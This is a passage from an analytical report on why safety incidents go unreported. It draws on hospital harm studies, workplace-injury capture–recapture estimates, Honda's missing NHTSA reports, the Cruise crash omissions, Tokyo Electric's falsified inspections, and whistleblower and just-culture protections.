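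Positive dependence is the more likely problem with a firm-run scheme, because the employer often supplies both records. A manager who keeps an injury out of the log has a similar reason to discourage an insurance claim. In that case, capture–recapture underestimates how many injuries go unreported. Failed matches raise the estimate, because each pair of records that researchers fail to link makes m too small.

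*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* tested the method in Norway by comparing estimates based on two registers of deaths at work with the number of deaths recorded across four registers. It found no significant difference. That is encouraging, but deaths are harder to overlook than strained backs, and all four registers may have missed some of the same deaths.

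### Harm that hospitals did not record

The physicians who reviewed the 2018 charts identified 299 harm events at 179 hospitals. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured those events, and published the results in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals replied in 2023 about 266 of the events. Their systems had missed 49% of these and captured 35% (94 events). HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. The share missed in the sample was therefore between 49% and 65%, depending on how many of the unclear cases the hospitals had recorded.

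Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, usually because they were known complications or side effects of treatment. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the other reasons. Staff found 20% of the missed events hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and 4% happened after discharge. For 16%, the hospital did not normally record that kind of event (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%). Some hospitals required a report only when harm led to serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Staff thought only 8% of the missed events should have been caught by their systems.

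The hospitals therefore did much better by their own standards than the 49% suggests. Eight per cent of the missed events is only about ten, compared with the 94 that the hospitals captured. Part of the gap comes from HHS OIG's broad definition of harm, which included side effects of properly delivered treatment. In the 2022 review, physicians judged 56% of harm events not preventable. A hospital could reasonably argue that an expected reaction to a necessary drug does not call for an incident report.

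Medicare's rules require hospitals to track "adverse patient events" without defining them, so each hospital decides what counts. A hospital that defines them narrowly enough can have almost no under-reporting by its own definition and still know little about how often its patients are harmed. HHS OIG found that an event reportable at one hospital might not be reportable at another, so the hospitals' totals aren't comparable.

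Narrow definitions don't explain all under-reporting, because some unreported events are hard to mistake for anything else. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025) lists a study which found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, so the usual under-reporting of milder cases does not explain the gap.

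Hospitals missed a larger share of the harm from surgery and other procedures than of other harm. They probably missed 73% of surgical events. Becker's Hospital Review says instead that surgery and procedures accounted for 73% of missed events, which cannot be right, because they caused only 22% of all harm events in the 2022 review. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of events and other hospitals missed 46%. HHS OIG thought this difference might reflect the complexity of care at teaching hospitals.

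Hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which HHS OIG had enough information to assess the follow-up. Eleven of those investigations led to changes such as staff training or closer monitoring. Hospitals gave similar reasons for not investigating events as for not recording them. They thought the harm was expected or not preventable, or they had already dealt with the cause.

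### What hospitals passed on

HHS OIG also checked which of the 94 captured events the hospitals had to report to outside bodies. Its companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), identified 15 such events, of which hospitals had reported five. Nine were infections that hospitals had to report to a national database under the rules of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals reported four of those. Eight fell under state rules, and hospitals reported one. (Two events came under both sets of rules.)

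The seven events that were never reported to states included two that contributed to patients' deaths and two that caused permanent harm. In one of the fatal cases, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery. HHS OIG's physician thought the hospital should have told the state, and the hospital's staff could not confirm whether they had. HHS OIG counted "Don't know" answers as not reported, so it may have missed a few reports that hospitals made but could no longer trace.

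Confusion about the rules probably explains some of the other failures. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because it thought the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's reviewers found that the infection developed more than three days after admission. With only 15 events, the true reporting rate is very uncertain. If these events were a simple random sample, the rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

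### Have hospitals improved since 2012?

HHS OIG had done a similar study of patients discharged in October 2008, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). It found that hospitals had captured 40 of 293 harm events, missing 86%. In its 2025 memo, HHS OIG wrote that the fall from 86% to 49% "suggests improvement", but the two studies addressed different questions.

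The 2012 study asked 189 hospitals whether an incident reporting system had captured each event. HHS OIG interpreted "incident reporting system" fairly broadly, including specialised systems such as logs of infections and skin wounds, which accounted for 11 of the 40 captured events. However, it treated chart reviews and screening of administrative data as separate methods of detection, even though about half of the 34 administrators it interviewed said their hospitals used each of them. The 2025 study asked about incident reporting "or other surveillance systems". Hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). Some of the extra events captured in 2018 might therefore not have counted as captured in the earlier study.

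Even in the 2012 study the boundary was not perfectly sharp, because 16 of its 40 reports began with a safety assessment or routine screening by staff, who then filed a report. A hospital that used chart reviews to prompt incident reports would have received credit for those events in both studies.

The improvement also looks larger when measured by the share of events missed, which fell by 37 percentage points. The 2012 study sorted every event into captured or missed, while the 2025 study left 16% unclear. It is fairer to compare the share that hospitals definitely captured, which rose by 21 percentage points, from 14% to 35%.

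The delay before records were requested probably had the opposite effect. HHS OIG warned in 2012 that hospitals might have lost some records in the two years between the events and its request. In the later study the gap was about five years, so hospitals may have captured more events in 2018 than they could find in 2023. On balance, hospitals' systems probably capture a larger share of harm than they used to, but these figures are not good evidence that staff report more of it.

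Hospitals' reporting to states shows no sign of improvement. In the 2008 sample, state reporting rules covered 35 events, but hospitals reported only three events of any kind to the states. In the 2018 sample, hospitals reported one of the eight events they were required to report, and those eight exclude any reportable events that the hospitals had failed to capture.

The 2012 study still offers useful evidence about causes. Administrators thought that staff had not seen 62% of all the events as reportable. Another 25% were events that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Even if staff had reported all of those, the share captured would have risen only from 14% to 38%. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, a familiar kind of accident, but only one of 17 events related to catheters. They had reported two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability.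 None of the hospitals where HHS OIG interviewed administrators kept a list of events that staff had to report.

Fear of punishment is not among the reasons, but administrators gave those reasons, and staff who were afraid might not have told them. In 2012, HHS OIG proposed a shared list of reportable events, and the two federal agencies responsible agreed to create one. In 2025, OIG recommended that the agencies agree on common definitions of harm, and its tracker still lists that recommendation as open and unimplemented.

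### Workplace injuries

*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) compared the BLS survey of employers' injury logs with other records in Michigan for 1999 to 2001. One comparison matched individual workers in the survey to workers' compensation records, which are insurance claims for injuries at work, for cases with more than seven days off work. Weighted to represent the whole state, the survey had 30,800 cases a year and the two sources combined had 79,379. The capture–recapture estimate of the total was 95,033. The survey had therefore missed 61% of the known cases and about 68% of the estimated total.

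They then applied the capture–recapture result to every injury and illness in Michigan, including those with little or no time off. This gave an estimate of 869,034 cases a year, about three times the BLS figure of 281,567. This is a large extrapolation, since the matched cases made up only about 11% of the cases in the BLS estimate. The matched data don't show whether employers miss minor injuries at the same rate.

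A second comparison in the same paper gave a much lower figure. Rosenman and colleagues matched companies instead of individuals across five databases, and took the largest number of cases that any database held for each company. By this count, there were 386,402 cases a year, and the BLS survey missed about 26% of them. They designed the comparison to be conservative by assuming that a company's cases in different databases are the same people. If a log lists ten workers and the compensation records list ten others, this method counts ten injuries instead of twenty. The true share missed probably lies between the two results, but the range is wide.

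The 68% could be too high or too low. The compensation records included claims that employers disputed, and some of those injuries may not have come from work. The BLS survey did not collect social security numbers, so the researchers had to link some records by name, age, employer and date, and any failed matches would have inflated the total. But Michigan employers fill in both the survey and the first compensation report, so any injury an employer hid from both would have made the estimate too low.

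Boden and Ozonoff (2008) extended the work to six more states in *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, linking individual cases in the BLS survey with compensation claims from the late 1990s and early 2000s. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made* cites the totals from a six-state study of this kind: BLS missed almost 340,000 lost-time injuries, the compensation systems missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither. With the basic formula, those numbers imply a total of roughly 890,000 injuries. The BLS survey would then have missed about 38% of them, and the compensation records that researchers use to test the survey would have missed about 20%.

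BLS's 2008 article presented the estimates of 20% to 70% alongside other research that disputed them. Nestoriak and Pierce's *Comparing Workers’ Compensation claims with establishments’ responses to the SOII* (2009) re-examined Boden and Ozonoff's comparison for BLS. The agency also carried out and funded studies that matched more records, counted amputations and carpal tunnel cases from several sources, and interviewed employers about how they kept their logs. Boden later worked with the two BLS economists on *Using Capture‐Recapture Analysis to Identify Factors Associated with Differential Reporting*, which looked for the characteristics of cases that one source was more likely to miss. These characteristics are more useful to a regulator than the overall percentage because they show where to look for missing reports.

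More recent evidence from Michigan avoids the problems of sampling and weighting. Employers must report work-related amputations and hospital stays directly to OSHA, and Michigan also collects reports from hospitals and emergency departments. *Nonfatal Occupational Injury Surveillance Data* (Rosenman, Reilly and Wang, 2024) found that employers had reported only 42% of amputations and 44% of injuries and illnesses that required inpatient treatment. An amputation is hard to overlook or mistake for an old injury, so most of the missing reports must be lost after the event, when an employer does not know the rule, never learns of the injury, doubts that it happened at work or wants to avoid higher insurance costs.

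Large employers reported 68% of amputations and small ones 18%. Unionised workplaces reported 93%. Unions may make reporting safer or more routine, but unionised workplaces also tend to be larger, which may explain part of their higher rate. The missing reports had practical consequences, as inspectors who visited workplaces where amputations had occurred found the hazard uncorrected at 55% of them.

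### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The table includes one figure from GAO's railroad audit for contrast. Leigh and colleagues calculated the table's figure for farms, which *Estimating of the costs of nonfatal occupational injuries and illnesses* cites. The causes are those the researchers proposed or that follow from the scheme's design, and few of the studies tested them.

| Setting | Source | How researchers found the missing events | Share missed | Main cause |
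|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 2008 | HHS OIG | Nurses and physicians reviewed charts | 86% | Staff did not see the event as reportable |
| US hospitals, 2018 | HHS OIG | Nurses and physicians reviewed charts | 49%, with 16% unclear | Staff did not regard the event as harm |
| Reports hospitals owed to outside bodies, 2018 | HHS OIG | Reviewers compared captured events with the rules | 10 of 15 | Confusion about the rules |
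| Michigan workplaces, over seven days off, 1999–2001 | Rosenman and colleagues | Matching, then capture–recapture | 61%, rising to 68% | Not established |
| Workplaces in six states, lost-time injuries | Boden and Ozonoff | Capture–recapture | About 38%, calculated from rounded totals | Not established |
| Amputations at Michigan workplaces | Rosenman and colleagues | Comparison with hospital and other records | 58% | Possibly ignorance of the rule, doubts about the cause or insurance costs |
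| US farms | Leigh and colleagues | Comparison with employment data | 73.7% on crop farms, 81.9% on animal farms | Partly that the BLS survey excludes small farms |
| Two CSX railroad divisions, 1987 | GAO | Auditors read the railroad's own files | About 9% of reportable injuries | Departments did not share information |

The railroad and hospital figures in the table count different things, so they don't show that railroads were more honest than hospitals. GAO's 9% leaves out every worker who kept quiet about an injury, while HHS OIG counted even harm that nobody at the hospital had recognised. If GAO had interviewed track workers about their injuries, its figure would almost certainly have been higher.

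The definitions differ just as much. The hospital studies counted side effects that needed treatment, the Michigan amputation study counted one unmistakable type of injury, and the farm figures include injuries that the BLS survey is not designed to collect. That survey excludes owners of farms with ten or fewer employees, so an injury on such a farm can be missing from the data without anyone having failed to report it.

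An industry can also appear to under-report more because there is better outside evidence to check its reports against. Michigan's hospitals send records of injured workers to the state, which can then find injuries that employers didn't report. Where no such second source exists, researchers may find few missing events because they have no other records to check.

Comparisons within one study are safer because the definition and the second source stay the same. In the Swedish data, under-reporting was 22.6% among workers in precarious employment and 15% among those in standard jobs. Such a comparison can still mislead if the second source covers one group better than the other. A temporary worker with neither an employer's report nor an insurance claim is missing from both sources, and capture–recapture can only estimate how many such workers there are.

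## When the firm knows and the regulator does not

Hospitals reported only five of the 15 harm events that they had captured and were required to report to outside bodies. When an organisation fails to report an event it knows about, staff may have read the reporting rule narrowly, a computer system may have failed to send the record, or someone may have decided to hide it. Whatever the cause, the event is missing from the regulator's database.

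### Keeping an injury below the line

In the United States, employers with more than ten workers must record a work-related injury if it leads to lost work time or to medical treatment other than first aid, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted by the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2009). OSHA counts closing a cut with adhesive strips as first aid, but counts stitches as medical treatment. A doctor might reasonably choose either for a moderately deep cut, so whether the employer has to record the injury can depend on that choice.

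An employer that wants a low injury count therefore has a reason to influence the treatment. GAO surveyed occupational health practitioners, the clinicians who treat injured workers, for *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009). Over a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to undertreat an injury so that it would not have to be recorded. According to the trade publication Workforce, more than half felt pressure from employers to play down injuries and illnesses, and 47% felt similar pressure from workers. One practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker to several providers until he found one who would certify that first aid was enough.

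These percentages count practitioners, so we cannot use them to estimate how many injuries are missing from employers' logs. A doctor who resisted pressure once in a career and a doctor who gave in every week would both answer yes. GAO also found that some of the people who kept the logs did not understand the recording rules, which produces errors even without pressure.

This kind of loss is hard to detect because the paperwork can be entirely accurate. If a manager persuades a doctor to use strips where stitches would have been better, the worker did receive only first aid. An auditor who compares the log with the clinic's notes will find that they agree. The plastics-plant manager with the $200 test was easier to catch, because the test contradicted the rule. To find the under-treated cut, an inspector would have to talk to the worker or judge whether the treatment suited the wound. GAO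 recommended that OSHA require its inspectors to interview workers when they audit injury records.

### Honda's missing deaths and injuries

Car makers apply a different test for what to report. Every three months they must send "early warning" reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, which uses them to look for defects. Congress created the duty in the TREAD Act of 2000, and the first reports covered July to September 2003. A maker must list each written claim or notice it receives that blames a death or injury on a possible defect. The limit to written claims and notices is sensible because a company could hardly track every casual remark about a crash that someone makes to one of its salespeople.

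Honda produced its reports from a computer system in which its law department already held files on these cases. Klein (2014) explained for Honda, in *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting*, how reports went missing. Many files began with a phone call. The clerk who opened the file could enter a date for an oral claim, a date for a written one, or neither. A program then selected files for the office that reported to NHTSA, and it skipped any file without a date for a written claim. If the caller later sent a letter, the case became reportable, but often nobody went back to fill in that date. The clerks did not know that the program depended on it, and neither did the colleagues who prepared the department's data-entry manual in 2007 and revised it in 2011.

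A second fault was in the codes for what had allegedly gone wrong. The law department used hundreds of codes, which the program had to translate into about 20 federal categories. The program could translate "lack of anti-lock brakes" but not the general heading "brakes", so a clerk who chose "brakes" could cause the program to omit the case from the report.

Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) attributed 431 missing death and injury incidents to these two faults. Another 1,298 were missing because Honda read the phrase "notice received by a manufacturer" to exclude documents that its own employees or contractors had obtained. If an injured driver phoned and a Honda investigator then collected the police report, Honda treated the case as oral, even if the report described an airbag that had failed to open.

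About three-quarters of the 1,729 missing incidents therefore came from the narrow reading, and a quarter from bad data handling. The larger group may include some doubtful cases, because Klein told his reviewers to count a file as reportable whenever they were unsure. But Honda acknowledged in NHTSA's *Consent Order* of December 2014 that its reading had wrongly excluded some documents. According to Latin Post's *Honda Recall 2014* (2014), more than half of the reports due were missing.

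NHTSA's staff noticed the gap because Honda had separately told them about some of the missing incidents. In December 2011 the company gave the agency a list of people killed or injured when airbag inflators made by Takata ruptured. Some of them did not appear in the early warning database. One was Ashley Parham, who died in 2009. Honda had told NHTSA about her crash that September, in an earlier list of ruptures, but then left it out of the quarterly report because the written-claim date was blank.

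NHTSA's staff phoned Honda about the discrepancy in January 2012. Honda agreed to investigate and report back but never did. That March, an office manager told Honda's law department to record all injury claims from the start of the year onward as written claims. Staff also pulled just over 100 older files that had neither an oral nor a written claim date. They missed every file with only an oral date, and they did not look for the coding fault.

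Honda commissioned Klein's audit in September 2014. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, had found evidence of missing reports and asked for a federal investigation, according to *Honda Fined $70 Million For Failing to Report Deaths and Injuries*. NHTSA opened one on 30 October (*ODI Resume*, 2016). Two months later Honda agreed to pay $35 million for not reporting deaths and injuries and another $35 million for not reporting several kinds of warranty claim. The U.S. Department of Transportation noted that $35 million was the most the law allowed for each series of violations.

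The consent order also required Honda to file the missing reports, write down its procedures, train staff every year and pay for two outside audits, which it had to publish without claiming legal privilege. Honda's own changes included a quarterly comparison of all new claims with those selected for reporting, much like the Chicago and North Western's monthly meeting. Nobody had been in charge of the whole flow of data, so Klein recommended giving one person that job.

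Klein concluded that the data faults were not a deliberate attempt to hide anything. The blank date field had also affected files on pressure washers and rototillers, which Honda had no duty to report. The missing cases were spread across car models roughly in proportion to sales, and they involved many kinds of alleged defect and mostly minor injuries. This is good evidence, but it comes from 396 files in the first stage of the review and does not cover the 1,298 incidents that Honda excluded because of how it read the rule. Klein relied on conversations with the manager responsible for Honda's reports to understand that reading, and he found no records from when the company set up its procedures.

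Klein's law firm also did the audit under an existing engagement with Honda. In a Q&A it prepared for the release, Honda (2014) asked whether the audit was independent and answered that it had requested a "comprehensive and transparent report".

By January 2012, some members of the company's law department knew that the reporting needed more work, so the pattern of missing files does not explain the company's silence after that date either. Klein reached no final conclusion about why they did not tell NHTSA sooner, but suggested that each may have thought someone else was dealing with it.

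### The standing order and the Cruise crash

NHTSA wanted information about crashes involving automated driving much faster than once a quarter. Its Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, covers companies that make or operate automated driving systems, and makers of "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. These companies may have to report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, though the severity threshold is higher for Level 2 cars than for driverless ones.

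NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the robotaxi company Cruise, signed in September 2024, sets out the crash-reporting deadlines that applied from April 2023. A company had to report specified crashes within one calendar day of learning about them and file an update on the tenth day. If it later learned anything materially new, it had to file another update by the 15th of the following month. The report had to include a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. Each day of non-compliance counted as a separate violation.

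On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise learned of the dragging within hours. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors on Cruise's behalf, and Cruise filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, had been told of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. The presenters planned to play a 45-second video without explaining what it showed. In the call with NHTSA, the part that showed the dragging did not play, and nobody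 from Cruise mentioned it.

Cruise omitted the dragging from both the one-day report it filed that afternoon and the ten-day report. It first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 3 November, a month after the crash. Yet Cruise had sent the agency the full video on 3 October, before filing the first report. NHTSA therefore had footage of the dragging from the first day, but the account in its crash database left it out. Anyone using the written reports to compare crashes would have misunderstood the worst one in Cruise's history.

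California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The Public Utilities Commission later fined the company $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information, a total of $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million under the consent order. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years and may revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement.

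That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. In its summary of the report, Cruise attributed the failure to poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials and a fixation on correcting early news stories that had blamed its car for the first collision. Some evidence supports this view. On 3 October, Cruise showed the full video to the San Francisco police, fire and transport departments and discussed the dragging with them, which would be odd if it wanted to hide the dragging from regulators.

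But a bad internet connection during a video call cannot explain the omissions in two written reports, filed eight days apart, on a form that asked for post-crash details. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators, and it worked for the companies it was investigating. Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, pointed out that its clients included both Cruise and Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise had good reasons to settle the criminal charge, so its admission is weaker evidence of intent than a trial verdict would have been.

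Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports under the standing order and added details to four of them about what its driving system had done. All four crashes were at low speed and caused no severe injury. So the company had left out its software's role at least a few times before, when much less was at stake. NHTSA's order required a plan for describing that role objectively in future.

NHTSA relaxed the standing order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle had to be towed, and they have to report minor crashes of driverless cars only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The extra days may improve the first account of a crash, but they also slow reporting. The damage threshold is more worrying, because it depends on the company's own estimate, as the railroads'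 accident threshold did.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had reported some crashes several months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and told the agency it had fixed the fault. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their written accounts of crashes from the public as confidential business information. NHTSA can still check these accounts against a video or a police report, but outsiders who know of a crash cannot see whether the company described it fully.

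### Tokyo Electric's inspection records

The evidence of deliberate concealment is much clearer at Tokyo Electric, Japan's largest power company. Its inspections in the late 1980s and 1990s found cracks and signs of cracking in the steel shrouds around reactor cores and in other parts, and staff left findings out of the inspection records or altered them. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected the reactors for General Electric, a contractor, wrote to the Japanese government. The nuclear regulator made the matter public in August 2002, announcing 29 suspected cases at three power stations.

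Investigators then found that staff had pumped air into the containment vessel of one reactor at Fukushima Daiichi during leak tests in 1991 and 1992 to make it appear airtight. The regulator ordered that reactor shut for a year. Tokyo Electric's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. Because staff had to pump in the air, the false test results could not have come from a misread rule or a blank field in a database.

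### Telling the causes apart

An investigator can rarely tell from one missing report why it is missing, but a large set is more useful because each cause tends to remove different events. A broken link between two databases loses trivial and serious cases alike, including records the firm had no reason to hide, as Honda's did with the pressure washers. A narrow reading of the reporting rules removes a whole category. If the reading was sincere, the firm should have applied it consistently and ought to be able to produce a note or manual that predates the regulator's questions. Someone concealing events will mostly hide those that would harm the firm most, so an investigator can check for concealment by comparing the missing cases with the reported ones by severity, cost and product.

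Errors that all favor the firm are some evidence of neglect, but weaker evidence of concealment than they first appear. A firm that reports too much is likely to notice, because its figures look bad and the regulator asks about them, while a firm that reports too little may hear nothing. Mistakes that make the firm look good therefore last longer than mistakes that make it look bad, even if nobody intended either. Honda's program skipped files for more than eight years before NHTSA's staff phoned.

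Establishing who knew what on the day the firm filed its report helps distinguish concealment from error. Honda's clerks did not know what effect their blank field had. Cruise's senior managers had discussed the dragging in meetings that same morning, so poor data flow is unlikely to explain the first report and even less likely to explain the second. Emails, chat messages and database access logs can settle such questions, but not always. Quinn Emanuel could tell which employees had opened Cruise's incident database but not whether they had looked at the photographs that showed the car had moved. The strongest evidence of concealment is an accurate record alongside an altered one, or a rigged test like Tokyo Electric's.

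The cause can also change over time. Honda's failure to report 431 incidents began as a data fault, but that no longer explained its silence once people in the law department knew of a problem and NHTSA was waiting for an answer. The cause affects which remedy would work. A clearer definition would not have fixed Honda's blank fields, and a better database would not have stopped Tokyo Electric. The cause matters less for a civil fine. NHTSA could penalise Honda for the missing reports without showing that anyone had meant to hide them, while the criminal charge against Cruise depended on intent.

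These three cases are known because someone outside the firm's reporting system had a second source: Honda's list of airbag ruptures, Cruise's video and a contractor's engineer. Nobody knows how many similar cases had no second source, so these three cannot show how common each cause is. They may also be unrepresentative in kind, because a data fault leaves evidence in the firm's files for a later auditor to find, but a manager who hides an event well leaves very little. The same caution applies to the incidents that AI developers have chosen to disclose.

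## Protecting the people who report

An engineer from outside Tokyo Electric exposed the company's false inspection records by writing to the government. But most incident reports have to come from a firm's own employees, who may risk a job or a professional licence by reporting. Governments and firms try to reduce that risk in four different ways, which people often call by one name, "non-punitive reporting". They forbid punishment for reporting, promise immunity for the reported error, keep the reporter's name secret, and limit how courts and regulators may use the report.

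### Four fears and four protections

Suppose an air traffic controller lets two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. She may worry that her manager will resent a report that makes the unit look bad. A non-retaliation rule forbids her employer to punish her for reporting, but not for the mistake itself. Her employer can still suspend her if it would have suspended any controller who made the same mistake, in which case she would have done better to keep quiet and hope nobody noticed.

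Immunity for the reported error reduces the risk of reporting it. The employer, the regulator or both promise not to punish the reporter for the mistake she discloses. The promise usually has exceptions, such as drunkenness, and it still allows consequences that the employer regards as safety measures, such as retraining or a transfer to other duties.

Keeping a reporter's name secret protects them from slights that a rule can't easily prohibit, such as coldness from colleagues or being passed over for promotion. This protection fails if the facts in the report identify them. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) found that readers could sometimes tell who was involved from the circumstances described in an aviation report, especially at organisations with few employees.

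Limits on how a report can be used address the fear that a prosecutor, a regulator or an injured passenger's lawyer will use it against the person who filed it. These limits usually don't cover other evidence of the same event. A prosecutor who has the radar recording, for example, may not need the report.

Secrecy is the hardest of these protections to provide in a firm-run scheme, because the employer receives the report. The employee must rely mainly on the employer's promises about how it will treat her, and on any law that makes those promises enforceable.

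### American rules against retaliation

The main protection for US railroad workers is section 20109 of title 49 of the United States Code, which OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* reproduces. A railroad may not dismiss, demote, suspend, reprimand or otherwise discriminate against an employee for telling it about a work-related injury, or for trying to. The section also protects employees who report hazards in good faith or give information to safety investigators, and those whom the railroad wrongly suspects of having reported something. OSHA also counts threats, lost overtime and reassignments that damage promotion prospects as retaliation.

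The statute also forbids railroads from denying, delaying or interfering with an injured employee's medical treatment, or disciplining anyone for following a doctor's treatment plan. It is therefore illegal for a railroad manager to steer an injured worker towards first aid to keep the injury out of the records, a practice some clinicians described to GAO.

An employee who suffers retaliation must complain to the Secretary of Labor within 180 days of learning of the punishment, and OSHA investigates. If the Secretary has not reached a final decision within 210 days, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can file a new case in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She may also receive punitive damages of up to $250,000.

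A worker doesn't have to prove that her report was the only reason she was punished, because the statute covers discrimination due "in whole or in part" to a protected act. The burdens of proof come from the airline whistleblower law, section 42121(b) of the same title, which requires her to show that her report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer can then escape liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. A railroad that dismisses every engineer who passes a red signal can therefore dismiss one who reported herself for it, if it can show that the report made no difference.

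The statute does little to keep names secret. The Departments of Transportation and Homeland Security may name an employee who told them about an alleged violation only with the employee's written consent, or to the Attorney General when they refer a case for enforcement. The railroad has no such duty, and it will normally know who reported an injury.

OSHA still finds retaliation against workers who report injuries. In August 2025 it ordered Union Pacific to reinstate an engineer the railroad had dismissed after the engineer reported an injury and sought treatment, according to OSHA's *US Department of Labor orders railroad company to reinstate worker* (2025). It also ordered the railroad to pay more than $300,000 in back pay, damages and lawyers' fees. Large railroads have had to keep a written policy against harassing injured employees since 1997. Based on OSHA's findings, that policy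 did not prevent this dismissal, though a single case can't show how often such policies fail.

For employers that keep OSHA injury logs, the equivalent rule is 29 CFR 1904.35, which requires a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries. A procedure is not reasonable if it "would deter or discourage a reasonable employee" from reporting accurately. OSHA's examples are making workers travel a long way to report, or making them report the same injury several times to different levels of management. OSHA also objects to requiring immediate reporting without allowing for the worker's circumstances. An end-of-shift deadline like Belt Railway's might fail that test, although railroads report injuries under FRA's rules instead.

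OSHA adopted these provisions in May 2016 and began enforcing them that December, according to its instructions to inspectors (OSHA 2016). Employers must also tell workers of their right to report injuries without retaliation. Retaliation was already illegal. OSHA's *Prohibition against discrimination* (2001) says section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act bars discrimination against an employee who reports an injury. But a worker has only 30 days to complain under section 11(c), and many people who have just lost a job won't know that.

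The 2016 rule gave OSHA a second route, in which the agency itself cites the employer. OSHA must then prove that the employee reported an injury, that the employer took adverse action, and that the report was the reason. Barab objected in *OSHA weakens workers protections against retaliation for reporting injuries* that the agency later narrowed the rule in a memo. That dispute was mainly about safety bonuses and drug tests after accidents. Unlike a railroad employee, a worker still can't bring her own lawsuit under either provision, so she depends on OSHA to take up her case.

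### Just culture and who draws the line

Neither American rule gives immunity for the reported error. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied to civil aviation since November 2015, gives limited immunity. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an employer may not treat people worse because of information in an incident report, whether they wrote the report or are only mentioned in it. Protecting the people mentioned matters because pilots and controllers often report each other's mistakes. National authorities may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they learned of only from a report. Nobody may use the report against the people in it in any disciplinary or administrative proceedings that do go ahead.

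The regulation also restricts access to names. Inside the firm, only the staff who handle reports may see them, unless an investigation makes wider access absolutely necessary. National databases may not contain them. Member states and firms may use the information only to maintain or improve safety, never to assign blame or liability.

All this depends on just culture, the principle that people should not be punished for honest errors but can be for recklessness. The regulation withdraws protection for wilful misconduct and for "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, explained why such limits are needed in the foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The "no-blame" approach of the 1990s, he wrote, ignored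 people who deliberately and often repeatedly did dangerous things, and offered no way to tell culpable acts from blameless ones. He reported "general indications" that aviation organisations judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If that is right, most people have little to fear from a just-culture rule, but the figure rests on the organisations' own judgements.

Under the EU regulation, the employer first decides whether an act is protected, using internal rules that it writes after consulting staff representatives. Each country must also designate a body to which employees can complain if their employer breaks the rules. Courts can also rule on the act, because the bar on proceedings is subject to national criminal law. A controller deciding whether to report may therefore have to predict how both her manager and a prosecutor would judge the act.

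In the early 2000s, New Zealand's aviation regulator passed information from a safety investigation to its enforcement staff only if it found recklessness. But the Civil Aviation Act still made carelessness an offence, so pilots had to trust the regulator's director to use his discretion leniently. The regulator believed that this was why many people hesitated to report, and it wanted Parliament to change the Act.

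Alaska Airlines, another of the Global Aviation Information Network's case studies, generally promised not to discipline employees after an error investigation, but it excluded anyone who showed a general lack of care through a series of errors. It defined a series as "anything over one". Managers decided who was excluded, and they were supposed to weigh the risk and the employee's history first. Many of them may have been lenient, but an employee who had already reported one mistake still had a reason to keep quiet about the next.

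### What happened in Denmark

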